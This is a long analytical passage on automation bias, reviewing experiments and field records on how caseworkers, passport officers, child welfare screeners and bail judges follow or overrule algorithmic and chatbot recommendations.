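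The condition about a clear alarm is the hardest to meet in casework. A plant operator responds to a signal that something has gone wrong, but a caseworker who gets a wrong flag sees a signal that the claimant has done something wrong, and has to doubt it with nothing on the screen to mark it as a mistake. For some errors, an agency could create a separate alarm, such as a warning that a claimant whose travel record shows no return has just been paid by a British employer. If caseworkers had time to act on that warning, their task would be close to the operator's, and an assessor could credit their response in much the same way. Catching wrong flags that set off no such warning would still depend on a caseworker becoming suspicious unprompted, so good results on errors with a warning should not earn credit for errors without one.

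## Whether reviewers notice wrong recommendations in controlled tests

In an experiment, researchers know which recommendations are wrong, so they can measure how often people suspect a wrong one without being prompted. They give participants a series of cases with advice, some of it incorrect, and count how often participants accept the incorrect advice. An agency seldom knows which recommendations are wrong in its own caseload, where a wrong flag that a caseworker confirmed looks much like a correct one.

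### What the tests compare

If caseworkers confirm 40% of the wrong flags in a test, the tool may have misled them, or they may have found those claims suspicious anyway. Researchers can tell which by giving the same claims to a group without the tool. That group may also make many mistakes, since ordinary benefits decisions contain many errors. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (2026) cites estimates that 20–40% of decisions in the US Department of Labor's workers' compensation system and 44% of food stamp denials are wrong. Other experiments compare advice presented as a machine's with the same advice presented as a human expert's. This shows whether people trust the machine more, but not whether they would have decided better with no advice.

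*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) distinguishes errors of commission, where someone follows a wrong output, from errors of omission, where someone fails to act because the system gave no alert. Most experiments on advice measure errors of commission, so they provide little evidence about whether reviewers notice fraudulent claims that a tool never flags.

People follow wrong advice for different reasons. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* calls automation bias "weak" when users don't check easily available contrary evidence, and "strong" when they know about the evidence and follow the system anyway. Counting accepted errors doesn't distinguish the two, though an agency would need different remedies for them. More time to read the file might help a caseworker who never opens it, but not one who has seen a payslip that contradicts the system's flag and still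 trusts the flag.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes a way to isolate cases where people defer to an AI despite knowing the correct answer. About 420 psychology students answered questions and rated their confidence. An AI assistant then disputed the correct answer that each student was most confident in. Confidence in these answers averaged 95%, so ignorance could not explain why a student gave way.

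### Passport officers and lookalikes

The Australian Passport Office uses face recognition to catch people who apply for a second passport under another name. The software compares the applicant's photo with those of existing passport holders and returns the closest matches, and an officer decides whether any of them is the applicant. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) built a test from real passport photos and lists of eight faces returned by the software. Half the lists included an older photo of the applicant, and the others contained only lookalikes.

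The 24 officers who did such checks as part of their daily work, with up to 18 seconds for each list, were right 48.1% of the time. A comparison group of 48 untrained students and members of the public scored 47.6%, and seven specialist facial examiners scored 69.1%. Answering "not there" every time would have scored 50% without catching any fraud, so overall accuracy is a crude measure of this work, and the kinds of error are more informative. When the applicant was on the list, the specialist examiners were as likely as everyone else to say the face was absent, but much less likely to pick the wrong face.

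Individual accuracy ranged from 20% to 85%, but was unrelated to years in the job. An earlier test without software had similar results. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), officers compared photos with people standing in front of them and accepted 14% of the fraudulent photos. Some officers were very accurate, but their accuracy was unrelated to their experience or training.

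The 2015 test measured how well officers review the software's lists, but it had no group working without the software, so it cannot show whether the software changed their judgement. It suggests why reviewing can be harder than deciding from scratch. The software picked the most similar faces from a database of more than a million, and the researchers think these were easier to mistake for the applicant than the faces people chose by hand for earlier studies. Face recognition has improved a great deal since 2015, but a better program searching a larger database may well return closer lookalikes.

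Later research on the same task moved from describing the problem to studying staffing. *Improving face identification with specialist teams* (2018) examines which employees should check the lists and how to select them.

### Whether people trust machines more than experts

Researchers in the Netherlands ran three survey experiments, published in 2023, on whether people in public-sector roles defer to algorithms. Participants saw a prediction about a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. Some learned that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert in any of the experiments, which had 605 participants, 904 participants and 1,345 civil servants.

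This is good evidence that officials do not defer to a machine simply because it is a machine. It is less reassuring about whether they correct its errors. If caseworkers followed 60% of wrong advice whether it came from an expert or a tool, this kind of experiment would find no automation bias, but 60% of the tool's wrong flags would still go through.

Kahn and colleagues also found little difference between the effects of human and AI advice. In 2025, they surveyed 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, surveyed in 2022, who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Participants had up to ten seconds to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then saw a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. Cadets changed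 it in 6.5% of rounds with AI advice and 6.1% of rounds with human advice, a difference that could easily be chance.

The two groups differed more from each other in how they handled the AI's mistakes:

| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in the practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Rounds in which people switched to the AI's wrong answer | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of switching when the AI was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
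| Rounds in which people did not switch after correct AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The second and fourth rows show shares of the easier rounds with AI advice, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the answer. The third row covers only rounds where the advice was wrong, and its figures are adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. On either measure, cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public.

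Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and AI training may explain the gap, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. Many members of the public may instead have been confused or not trying, since their 52% in practice is close to guessing when there are only two possible answers. The selection and timing of the cadet sample could also matter. Fewer than half of the invited cadets volunteered, and they took the survey three years later, when AI was more familiar.

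The fourth row is harder to interpret. The researchers treat it as algorithm aversion, meaning unwarranted rejection of good advice, and conclude that it is far more common than automation bias. They describe their sample as rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But the cadets' figures cover 516 rounds, and there would be only about 524 easier rounds with AI advice in total, given 236 cadets with five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine experimental conditions. The sample therefore seems to include nearly all of those rounds, even ones in which a cadet was already right and had no reason to switch.

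The same problem would make the automation-bias figures too low as a measure of uncorrected error. If a participant starts with a wrong answer and the AI gives the same one, the participant doesn't switch, so the mistake isn't counted as automation bias. In casework, this would happen when a claim misleads the tool and the caseworker in the same way.

### Advice that fits what people already believe

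The second Dutch experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. This pattern, called selective adherence, did not appear among the civil servants in the third experiment. They took part shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm, and the researchers think the scandal had made them more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but they might also have been guarded when answering a survey on the subject at that time.

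Dutch police officers showed a different form of selective adherence in *'Just like I thought'*, a 2023 experiment with a mock predictive policing system. They trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition. This could help them reject a faulty recommendation when their intuition is good, but it also limits how far a fair system can correct an officer's prejudice. At the benefits agency, selective adherence would lower the correction rate for claimants the caseworkers already distrusted.

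*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger test, run by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, of whether overseers stop discriminatory advice. The participants were 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of applicants. The applicants were real people who had already done an arithmetic task and played a lending game, and the results of those chosen determined the professional's pay. One group of professionals had no AI, another had an AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had an AI that used both and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans.

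The professionals followed the fair and the discriminatory AI about equally. In both cases, even when the AI's recommendation clearly favoured one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Yet this small influence was enough to change whether they favoured men or women. Professionals without AI favoured women, those with the fair AI treated men and women about equally, and those with the discriminatory AI favoured men. The discriminatory AI also led to discrimination against Italians, while the fair AI did not reduce nationality bias. An agency therefore can't assume that a tool has little influence just because staff often depart from its advice.

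In this experiment, a "wrong" recommendation means an unfair one. The professionals had some reason to follow the discriminatory models, which predicted applicants' results somewhat more accurately than the fair ones (about 91% against 85%). Most participants would have earned more by following either AI than they did with their own choices. In interviews afterwards, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

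Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that professionals overrode the fair AI to suit their own preferences and followed the discriminatory one more when it agreed with them. In their estimates, however, personal preferences affected choices just as strongly among professionals who had no AI. The simpler explanation seems to be that people brought their prejudices with them and the AI neither strengthened nor weakened those prejudices. Both explanations support the conclusion in EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

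People may follow biased advice much more closely in other settings. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment in which people picked three of five candidates to interview, first alone and then with neutral, moderately biased or severely biased advice. The researchers simulated the AI so they could control its bias. Participants' choices came to resemble the AI's.

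### Caseworkers with a chatbot

Language models give officials a different kind of advice, usually an explanation in fluent prose. Nava, a company that builds software for public services, developed a chatbot that explains benefit rules to caseworkers and cites its sources. Its evaluation included a randomised trial in which 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles answered difficult multiple-choice questions of the kind clients might ask. Experts had verified the correct answers. The control group saw no suggestions and got 49% right. The others saw chatbot suggestions whose overall accuracy the researchers had set at levels from 53% to 100%.

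Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that the suggestions improved caseworkers' accuracy by an average of 40%, with the largest gains in the most difficult client scenarios. If that is a relative increase, accuracy rose from 49% to about 69%. But this average combines the effects of right and wrong suggestions, so it doesn't show how often caseworkers corrected the wrong ones. Even the worst set of suggestions was slightly more accurate than the unaided caseworkers, so someone who accepted every one of them would have done a little better than the control group. Accepting every suggestion would look worse in a trial on easier questions, which caseworkers usually answer correctly.

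The trial's accuracy range is realistic for current models. On Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026), which tests how well AI helps people with food stamps, the best model scored 77% in October 2026. The benchmark's questions differ from the Los Angeles trial's, but an agency that deployed such a chatbot should expect its staff to see wrong advice regularly.

*The Decision to Verify* (2026) reports another experiment, in which people searched for information with a chatbot. Those who trusted chatbots more did better when the chatbot's answer was correct and worse when it was wrong. Signal detection theory predicts this if trust changes how readily people accept an answer without making them better at judging it. Familiarity with chatbots also lowered accuracy when the answer was wrong, so an agency should not count on experienced users to catch mistakes.

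The way an answer is written can also mislead readers. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which people treated a fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as evidence that an answer was accurate.

### Changing how people review

According to Kahn and colleagues, a 2025 review of automation bias research by Romeo and Conti found that the most effective designs get people to think critically about the output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can instead increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

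Having reviewers decide before they see the output can encourage independent judgement by keeping the output from anchoring their view, but they may still switch to a wrong recommendation. All participants in the aircraft experiment answered first, and members of the public still had an estimated 18% chance of switching to the AI's wrong answer.

Deciding first may also make people reluctant to accept good advice, since they have already committed themselves. Recording a provisional view takes time as well. If it added one minute to each of the benefits agency's 100,000 flags, the total would be about 1,670 hours a year, roughly the work of one full-time caseworker. The extra time may be justified where wrongful suspensions lead to evictions.

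Explanations do not always help. They had no effect on police officers' trust in the mock policing system. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, in The Parliament Magazine, reports an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked and several rounds of using it.

*From Text to Trust* (2025) had better results with a different approach. Participants predicted people's incomes or whether defendants would reoffend. They were given one AI model's recommendation and a language model's short analyses of individual facts. An analysis could contradict the recommendation, for example by suggesting that someone's education made a high income unlikely when the AI had predicted one. When an algorithm chose which analyses to show, participants made more accurate decisions and relied on the AI more appropriately.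 This probably worked better than an ordinary explanation because people saw evidence on both sides, whereas an explanation of why a tool flagged a claim mostly gives reasons to confirm the flag. The benefits agency could show the facts that count against a flag on the same screen.

Warnings about accuracy can change how much advice people accept without helping them tell good advice from bad. In the aircraft experiment, cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, but in only 4.6% when told that testing was still under way. Members of the public barely responded to the difference. Because the researchers had randomised whether the advice was correct, the adviser described as well tested was no more reliable than the other, and the cadets could only have followed more of both its right and wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues nonetheless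 take the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and relying more on well-tested advisers is sensible as a general habit.

The Joint Research Centre explicitly warned participants that relying on the discriminatory AI might lead them to discriminate. They still followed that AI as much as the fair one, though their pay gave them a reason to ignore the warning. A warning about a specific weakness, such as a tool's high error rate for self-employed claimants, might work better because caseworkers would know which flags to doubt. The experiments here did not test that kind of warning.

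There is less direct evidence that training helps than its popularity in official rules suggests. The cadets had more training than the public, but the researchers did not assign it at random. The facial examiners had more training than ordinary passport officers, but they also worked alongside other specialists and may have stayed in the role because they were good at it. White and colleagues could not separate these causes. They noted that some recommended methods of facial comparison had proved ineffective, while feedback and working in groups had improved accuracy in other studies. They proposed selecting staff by testing them on the task, which they expected to bring substantial gains at little cost. Because scores ranged from 20% to 85%, an agency might gain more by giving its best reviewers the hardest cases than by training everyone.

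*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) summarises research which found that accountability can reduce automation bias. What people are accountable for also matters. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers answered a question, saw an AI recommendation and could then revise their answer. Those with reason to worry about how relying on AI would look accepted fewer recommendations. To match this lower reliance in a control group, the researchers had to overrule a random 14% of the recommendations that group had accepted.

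A reduction of that size would do far more harm than good if it were random. The benefits agency's hurried office confirms 4,700 wrong flags and 94,050 right ones a year. Clearing 14% of each would correct 658 more errors but wrongly override about 13,170 more correct flags, or 20 for every error corrected. Caseworkers who felt watched would probably choose better than that, but judging them by how often they disagree with the tool gives them no reason to. Holding them accountable for whether their decisions turn out to be right would be safer, provided the agency can find out.

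### From a test session to a caseload

Experiments are good for comparing conditions, because random assignment leaves few other explanations for a difference between groups. A benefits agency could run one to learn whether caseworkers catch more errors with a new screen than with the old one. The share of errors they catch in the test is a less reliable guide to the share they will catch at work.

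Controlled tests may overstate how often reviewers notice errors, partly because researchers have to include many errors to get enough data in a short session. Half the lists in the 2015 passport test contained a match, but White and colleagues cite an estimate that only about one passport application in 400 is fraudulent. An officer checking the usual 60 lists a day would see a real match about once every seven working days. Rarer targets are generally harder to detect, so the researchers suspect that officers do substantially worse on the job.

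Participants also become wary when they see frequent errors. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. A test in which half the advice is wrong may therefore overstate the share of errors caseworkers would catch from a tool that is right 95% of the time. As tools improve, reviewers may correct a smaller share of the remaining mistakes.

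Test sessions are also short. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes and the passport officers' session about 40. *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, from 2018, summarises studies in which people got considerably worse at noticing mismatched faces over one long session, and also under time pressure. Caseworkers face both conditions. On the other hand, mistakes in a survey experiment have no real consequences, such as a household being evicted. The cadets earned only 0.1% of their course marks for taking part, and some people who click through a survey would take more care over a real claim.

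The design of an experiment can affect how far people follow advice. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models a judge's response to an algorithm as depending partly on how the researchers set up the trial. If that is right, an agency can't treat the rate of automation bias from one study as a fixed human trait and use it in its own risk assessment.

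Experiments on human review also lag behind changes in the tools. Much of the work on officials predates their everyday use of language models, and even the aircraft comparison published in 2026 relies on a public survey from 2022. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes this wider problem as an "evidence dilemma", in which AI advances quickly while evidence about its risks emerges slowly, and waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

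White and colleagues suggest testing officers at work by slipping known matches into the lists they already check. Officers would keep their real workload, but the test would be slow if the planted matches were as rare as real fraud. Planting 100 matches at a rate of one in 400 would take 40,000 lists, or about 670 days of one officer's work.

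## When officials overrule a tool in real casework

Planted errors are slow to collect, but agencies sometimes produce real ones by accident. Allegheny County's child welfare screening tool displayed some wrong scores for about a year and a half after its launch in August 2016 because of a fault in how it read the county's databases. Staff kept deciding cases during that period, so researchers could later check whether staff had followed the wrong scores less often than the right ones.

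### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

When someone calls the county's hotline, a call screener takes down the allegation, looks up the family's records and recommends whether to investigate. A supervisor makes the final decision. The tool used the county's records to calculate a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would enter foster care or that someone would report the family again. A foster-care score of 18 or more triggered the label "mandatory screen-in", but a supervisor could still decline to investigate after documenting the reasons.

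The fault made some database queries return zeros instead of the true values. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* compares the scores staff saw with the scores the model should have given for 11,802 reports. Staff investigated 66% of all reports that displayed the mandatory label, but only 57% of those that displayed it by mistake. They rejected 43% of the wrong labels and fewer than 34% of the right ones, so they could tell the two apart to some extent. The wrong labels did not cause all of the investigations that followed them, since staff investigated about 45% of all reports both before and after the tool arrived.

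Staff responded much better to scores that were too low than to scores that were too high. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the others. The extra investigations seem to have been worthwhile, since more than half of the investigated reports that had been scored too low led the county to offer the family services, compared with 15% of the others in that range. When the score was too high, staff showed little sign of adjusting for it except in the top bracket.

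This pattern is less helpful for the benefits agency than the reverse would be, because its caseworkers see only flagged claims and so can correct only false alarms. Allegheny's screeners take every call, whatever the score, so they have a chance to catch cases the tool underrates.

The screeners may not have suspected the tool. The original records were intact and staff could still open them, so a screener who read the file and reached an independent view would depart from a corrupted score without noticing the fault. Most of these screeners had also learned the job before the score was introduced. The same habits would have given much less protection if the records themselves had been wrong, or if the score had been calculated correctly but was still wrong for the family.

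Officials do not always catch underestimates more easily. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* also describes research on Maryland, where people had miscalculated recommended sentences for convicted defendants. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were too high, but were more likely to follow mistakenly low ones for violent offences.

### Departures that narrowed a racial gap

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compares workers' decisions in Allegheny County between August 2016 and May 2018 with a hypothetical policy in which the tool alone decided and every report scoring 15 or more was investigated. Under that policy, the county would have investigated 71% of the reports about Black children and 51% of those about white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. The workers investigated 62% and 53%, a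 gap of 9 points.

| Decision | Black children | White children |
|---|---|---|
| Tool and workers would both investigate | 48.6% | 33.3% |
| Tool would investigate, workers did not | 22.3% | 17.6% |
| Tool would not investigate, workers did | 13.1% | 19.5% |
| Neither would investigate | 15.9% | 29.5% |

The paper's text gives conflicting figures for the third row, so the table follows the paper's totals. Workers departed from the imaginary policy in about 36% of cases, in both directions and for both groups, so they were probably not simply correcting for race.

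Cheng and colleagues watched and interviewed 13 of the staff in 2021. Many thought the tool scored families with long records of using public services too high, and earlier research suggests that Black families more often have such records. The tool also took no account of the allegation itself. In one case it gave the top score of 20 to a family whose child was already in custody. The caseworker wanted to close the report because an investigation could achieve nothing, and the facts of the case are enough to show that this was reasonable.

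The gap was already down to 11.3 points in the year and a half before the tool arrived, so the drop from 20 points to 9 does not measure the effect of giving workers a tool. Cheng and colleagues cannot say whether the tool contributed to the small fall after that. Their evidence against automating the decision is clearer than their evidence for the tool. They also used corrected scores, so until the end of 2017 some workers were counted as disagreeing with scores they had never seen. The cut-off of 15 produces nearly the widest gap of any they tested, although the workers' gap was smaller at every cut-off from 10 upwards.

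Whether the workers were right depends on what they were supposed to achieve. The tool predicts two outcomes, removal from home and another report. Measured by those outcomes, the workers' decisions were accurate 46.5% of the time, compared with 51.0% for the tool alone. But many workers rejected those outcomes as a measure of danger. For example, divorced parents sometimes report each other out of spite, and a second report may have nothing to do with the first. Workers were looking for immediate threats, such as a house with no food. A narrower racial gap doesn't prove they were right either, because the two groups of children may need different amounts of help.

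Discretion can also widen racial disparities. Cheng and colleagues contrast their results with economist Alex Albright's research on bail, which found that judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white ones.

Even the override rate for this tool depends on what one counts. Staff declined to investigate 34% of the reports that displayed the mandatory label and 29% of those that should have displayed it. Cheng and colleagues put the figure at 21%, but they counted children rather than reports, so a report about three siblings counts three times, and they covered a period several months longer.

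### A score that arrives after the decision

In Douglas County, Colorado, teams of caseworkers discussed each report and reached a provisional decision. Teams that the county had chosen at random then looked at the score. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of 41 meetings covering 207 reports. Caseworkers spent about 12 minutes on each report, compared with ninety seconds in the hurried benefits office.

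The teams paid attention to very high and very low scores but mostly ignored the middle of the 20-point scale, where one caseworker called the scores "useless". The screen showed what share of children with each score later entered care, but nobody in the transcripts discussed it. The teams could have seen from those percentages why the middle of the scale was so unhelpful. Children scoring below 9 had less than a 5% chance of entering care within two years, and even those scoring 20 had only a 35% chance.

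Eiermann and colleagues found no case in which anyone questioned a score that matched the team's view. When a score disagreed with the team, the caseworkers looked for reasons why the tool might be wrong. They said it relied too much on old records, gave too much weight to factors such as parental drinking, or didn't account for a family already having a social worker. These were often fair points, since the tool did not use the current allegation, but the teams raised them only when they disagreed with the score.

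The score changed only two decisions. In both, the team had decided against an investigation but reconsidered after seeing a high score (16 and 20). Eiermann and colleagues found no significant relationship between scores and decisions overall, but their estimate is imprecise. By a rough calculation from its standard error, a score ten points higher could be associated with anything from a 60% fall to an 80% rise in the odds of an investigation.

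The researchers recorded these meetings soon after the tool was introduced, and the caseworkers knew they were being recorded, so the pattern may not have lasted. Still, it suggests that a correct score is unlikely to help when caseworkers decide first. The transcripts cannot show how often a correct score failed to help for this reason. Nobody knows whether the children were safe in the reports that the team closed despite scores of 19.

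### Outcomes that nobody observes

The same difficulty is more severe in courts. When a judge releases a defendant before trial, the court eventually learns whether that person missed a hearing or was arrested again, but it never learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem because the decision under study determines which cases have a known outcome, or "label".

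Suppose a tool recommends releasing 100 defendants. Judges release 88, of whom 22 miss court or are arrested again, and detain the other 12. The court's records don't show whether those 12 would have done the same if released, so each override may have prevented misconduct or jailed someone needlessly. If the judges had followed the tool every time, the misconduct rate could have been anywhere from 22%, if none of the 12 would have missed court or been arrested, to 34%, if all of them would have.

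It is tempting to assume that the 12 would have behaved like the 88, whose rate was 25%. But the judges may have detained them because of something that is not in the data, such as a threat to a witness. If so, the comparison flatters the tool. If the judges were reacting to something irrelevant, it may flatter the judges. Written out, a simple comparison between a judge and the tool gives:

observed difference = true difference + selection bias

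The selection bias is the misconduct rate for everyone the tool would release, minus the rate for the people in that group whom judges released. In the example, it lies between −3 and +9 percentage points, a range wide enough to reverse a conclusion about the judges.

Investigators at the benefits agency look into the flags that caseworkers confirm, so the agency can find out how many of those were wrong, but it can't detect wrong overrides because nobody investigates a flag once a caseworker clears it. In child welfare, the decision whether to investigate also changes the outcome. If nobody investigates, a child is less likely to enter foster care but more likely to be the subject of another report, so closing the case can look like a success or a mistake depending on which outcome is measured.

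### Which judges' overrides help

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) estimates what detained defendants would have done if released, using 37,855 bail cases from a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The court's 62 judges worked shifts, so defendants got a judge almost at random, and different judges saw similar groups of people. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score. The outcomes of those cases show roughly what would have happened if stricter judges had released the defendants they detained.

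Where no judge released everyone, the researchers extended the trend. If judges who release 80% of a group see 21% misconduct among those released, and judges who release 90% see 23%, a straight line gives 25% for releasing everyone. This assumes that the trend continues, which is safer when many judges already release close to 100%, as was usual in this city. Without the random element, simple best-case and worst-case assumptions would have put the share of judges who did worse than the tool anywhere from 0% to 98%.

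Angelova and colleagues then compared each judge with the tool at the judge's own release rate, so that leniency would not count as poor judgement. A lenient judge will see more misconduct than a strict one even if both rank defendants exactly as the tool does.

Judges overrode 18% of the tool's recommendations. They detained 12% of the defendants the tool would have released and released 54% of those it would have detained. At the same release rates, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher than under the tool alone. Nearly 70% of judges did no better than if they had picked their overrides at random. About 90% did worse than the tool, and the other 10% did better. Angelova and colleagues report the same split in the version published in the *Review of Economic Studies*.

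The better judges seem to have differed from the weaker ones in using information that the tool lacked. They did not override the tool more often, or for defendants who looked different on paper. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more people with out-of-state addresses, which did little to predict risk.

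The weaker judges made some overrides for reasons unrelated to the defendant. After hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they became stricter with everybody. A graph in NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) shows their release rate falling by about 12 percentage points at its lowest, while the better judges' rate barely changed. The extra detentions did not detectably reduce misconduct rates.

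The court would struggle to let only the good judges override the tool, because the estimates for individual judges were generally too imprecise to identify them, even with an average of some 600 cases each. The good judges had similar experience and politics to the others, though fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. A benefits office with a dozen caseworkers and no random assignment would have even less chance of identifying its best reviewers from their ordinary records.

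These judges also worked in unusual conditions. They generally decided from a written report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes, and the law required them to consider only the risk of misconduct. The study shows that most of them would have done better to follow the tool, but not whether having the tool improved or worsened their decisions.

### What a recommendation changes

Researchers can answer that last question with a randomised trial. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes the first such trial in a real court, in Dane County, Wisconsin. In randomly selected cases, a judge received the Public Safety Assessment, a set of pretrial risk scores, with a recommendation on whether to require cash bail. In the other cases, the judge decided without either.

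*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes a trial of 1,891 cases in which decisions followed the tool's recommendation 70% of the time when it was available. The rates of wrongly strict and wrongly lenient decisions did not differ significantly from those in the control group. With 1,891 cases split into two equal groups, a simple comparison has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so the trial makes a large effect unlikely but does not rule out a small one.

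The 70% also includes cases in which the judge would have made the same decision anyway. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) therefore compares the recommendations with decisions in cases where the judge saw them and in cases where the judge didn't. Few agencies have such a baseline, since they usually give a new tool to everyone at once.

According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, later analysis of the trial found that the tool alone made more errors than the judges alone and recommended unnecessary cash bail. Overriding this tool could therefore often have been right, whereas in the mid-Atlantic city it was usually a mistake. The override rates, about 30% in Wisconsin and 18% in the mid-Atlantic city, would not have revealed this difference.

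*Triage Score* (2026), which reports a second trial, in Utah, handles the missing outcomes differently. Its data include all the information that judges had when they decided, which makes it more plausible that no hidden factor explains whom they released. The paper also warns that "release" in its data means the judge's decision. Some of those defendants stayed in jail because of other charges, and a researcher who overlooked this could mistake the effect of detention for good behaviour.

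Sentencing is harder to evaluate because it has more than one legitimate aim. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied a Virginia system meant to divert low-risk offenders from prison. They found that judges changed their sentences in response to its risk scores, but with no detectable gain in public safety or fall in imprisonment. In a 2019 version of the paper, they reported that judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

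That version of *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* gives one reason why the scores achieved so little. Judges were systematically lenient with young defendants, who are more likely than older ones to reoffend. Measured by reoffending alone, these overrides were errors. But many people think an 18-year-old deserves a lighter sentence than a 40-year-old for the same crime, and a judge who overrides the tool for that reason understands the risk but rejects the tool's goal. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that Black defendants also received longer sentences relative to the recommendations, which is harder to defend.

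### Near-total acceptance

Officials seem to have rarely overruled some European tools. According to the most often repeated figures, staff in Polish job centres changed the category that a profiling tool gave to unemployed people in about 0.6% of cases, and Catalan prison staff departed from RisCanvi, which rates prisoners' risk of reoffending, in about 3%. Spanish police reportedly kept the risk level from VioGén, which assesses the danger to women who report violence by a partner, in about 95% of cases. These percentages are usually quoted without the number of cases or a clear period, so they are much weaker evidence than the American records.

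Override rates still allow a rough check on how many of a tool's errors staff correct, because each correction requires an override. If 5% of the Polish tool's categories were wrong, an override rate of 0.6% means that staff corrected at most 12% of those errors. For staff to have corrected even half, the tool would have had to be wrong in no more than 1.2% of cases, which is hard to believe of a short questionnaire that sorted people into three groups. At the same 5% error rate, staff could have corrected up to 60% of errors in the Catalan case and all of them in the Spanish one. A low override rate alone is weak evidence of careless review, because the careful benefits office also overrides fewer than 4% of its flags.

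Spanish officers could raise VioGén's risk level but not lower it, so the 5% rate counts only increases. Accounts of the Polish system say staff rarely overruled it because of short interviews, fear of supervisors and a belief that the computer was objective. Neither rate describes a tool now in use, because Poland abandoned its profiling in 2019, after its Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the legal basis for it, and Spain introduced a new version of VioGén in 2025.

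### Why officials depart from some tools and not others

Officials who have information from another source can have a basis for disagreeing with a tool. Allegheny's screeners had heard the call, and the best bail judges used facts that the tool left out. A job-centre clerk who has a few minutes and the same questionnaire as the tool has little basis for disagreeing with it. But extra information doesn't guarantee a better decision. Every judge in the mid-Atlantic city got the same kind of report, and most of them made poor use of the extra information in it.

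It also matters whether officials can detect an error when they make the decision. If a tool shows zero earlier reports for a family that has ten, anyone can find the mistake by opening the file, but no file shows whether a defendant will return to court in three months. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* points out that most research on automation bias concerns tasks where people can check the facts, such as a pilot diagnosing a fault, while research on people who reject good advice mostly concerns predictions. A fraud flag can involve either kind of task. A caseworker could check today whether a claimant has moved abroad, but a score for the "likelihood of fraud" gives them much less to check.

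Officials can face consequences for departing from a tool, and agencies largely control those consequences. In Allegheny, reports that would have qualified for the mandatory label led to an investigation 58% of the time before the tool was introduced and 71% afterwards, with a sharp jump in the launch month. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, spent about 37 hours observing and interviewing the county's staff and found that organisational pressure was one influence on how far staff relied on the score. Even in Douglas County, where the score had no formal force, one team worried that a supervisor would reverse its decision because of the score.

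A recommendation can also influence officials, whether or not they believe it, by reducing the consequences they face for a mistake. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied bail judges who received recommendations in only some cases. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. Albright considers this consistent with a change in the consequences for the judge, who can perhaps put part of the blame on the tool if a released defendant commits a crime.

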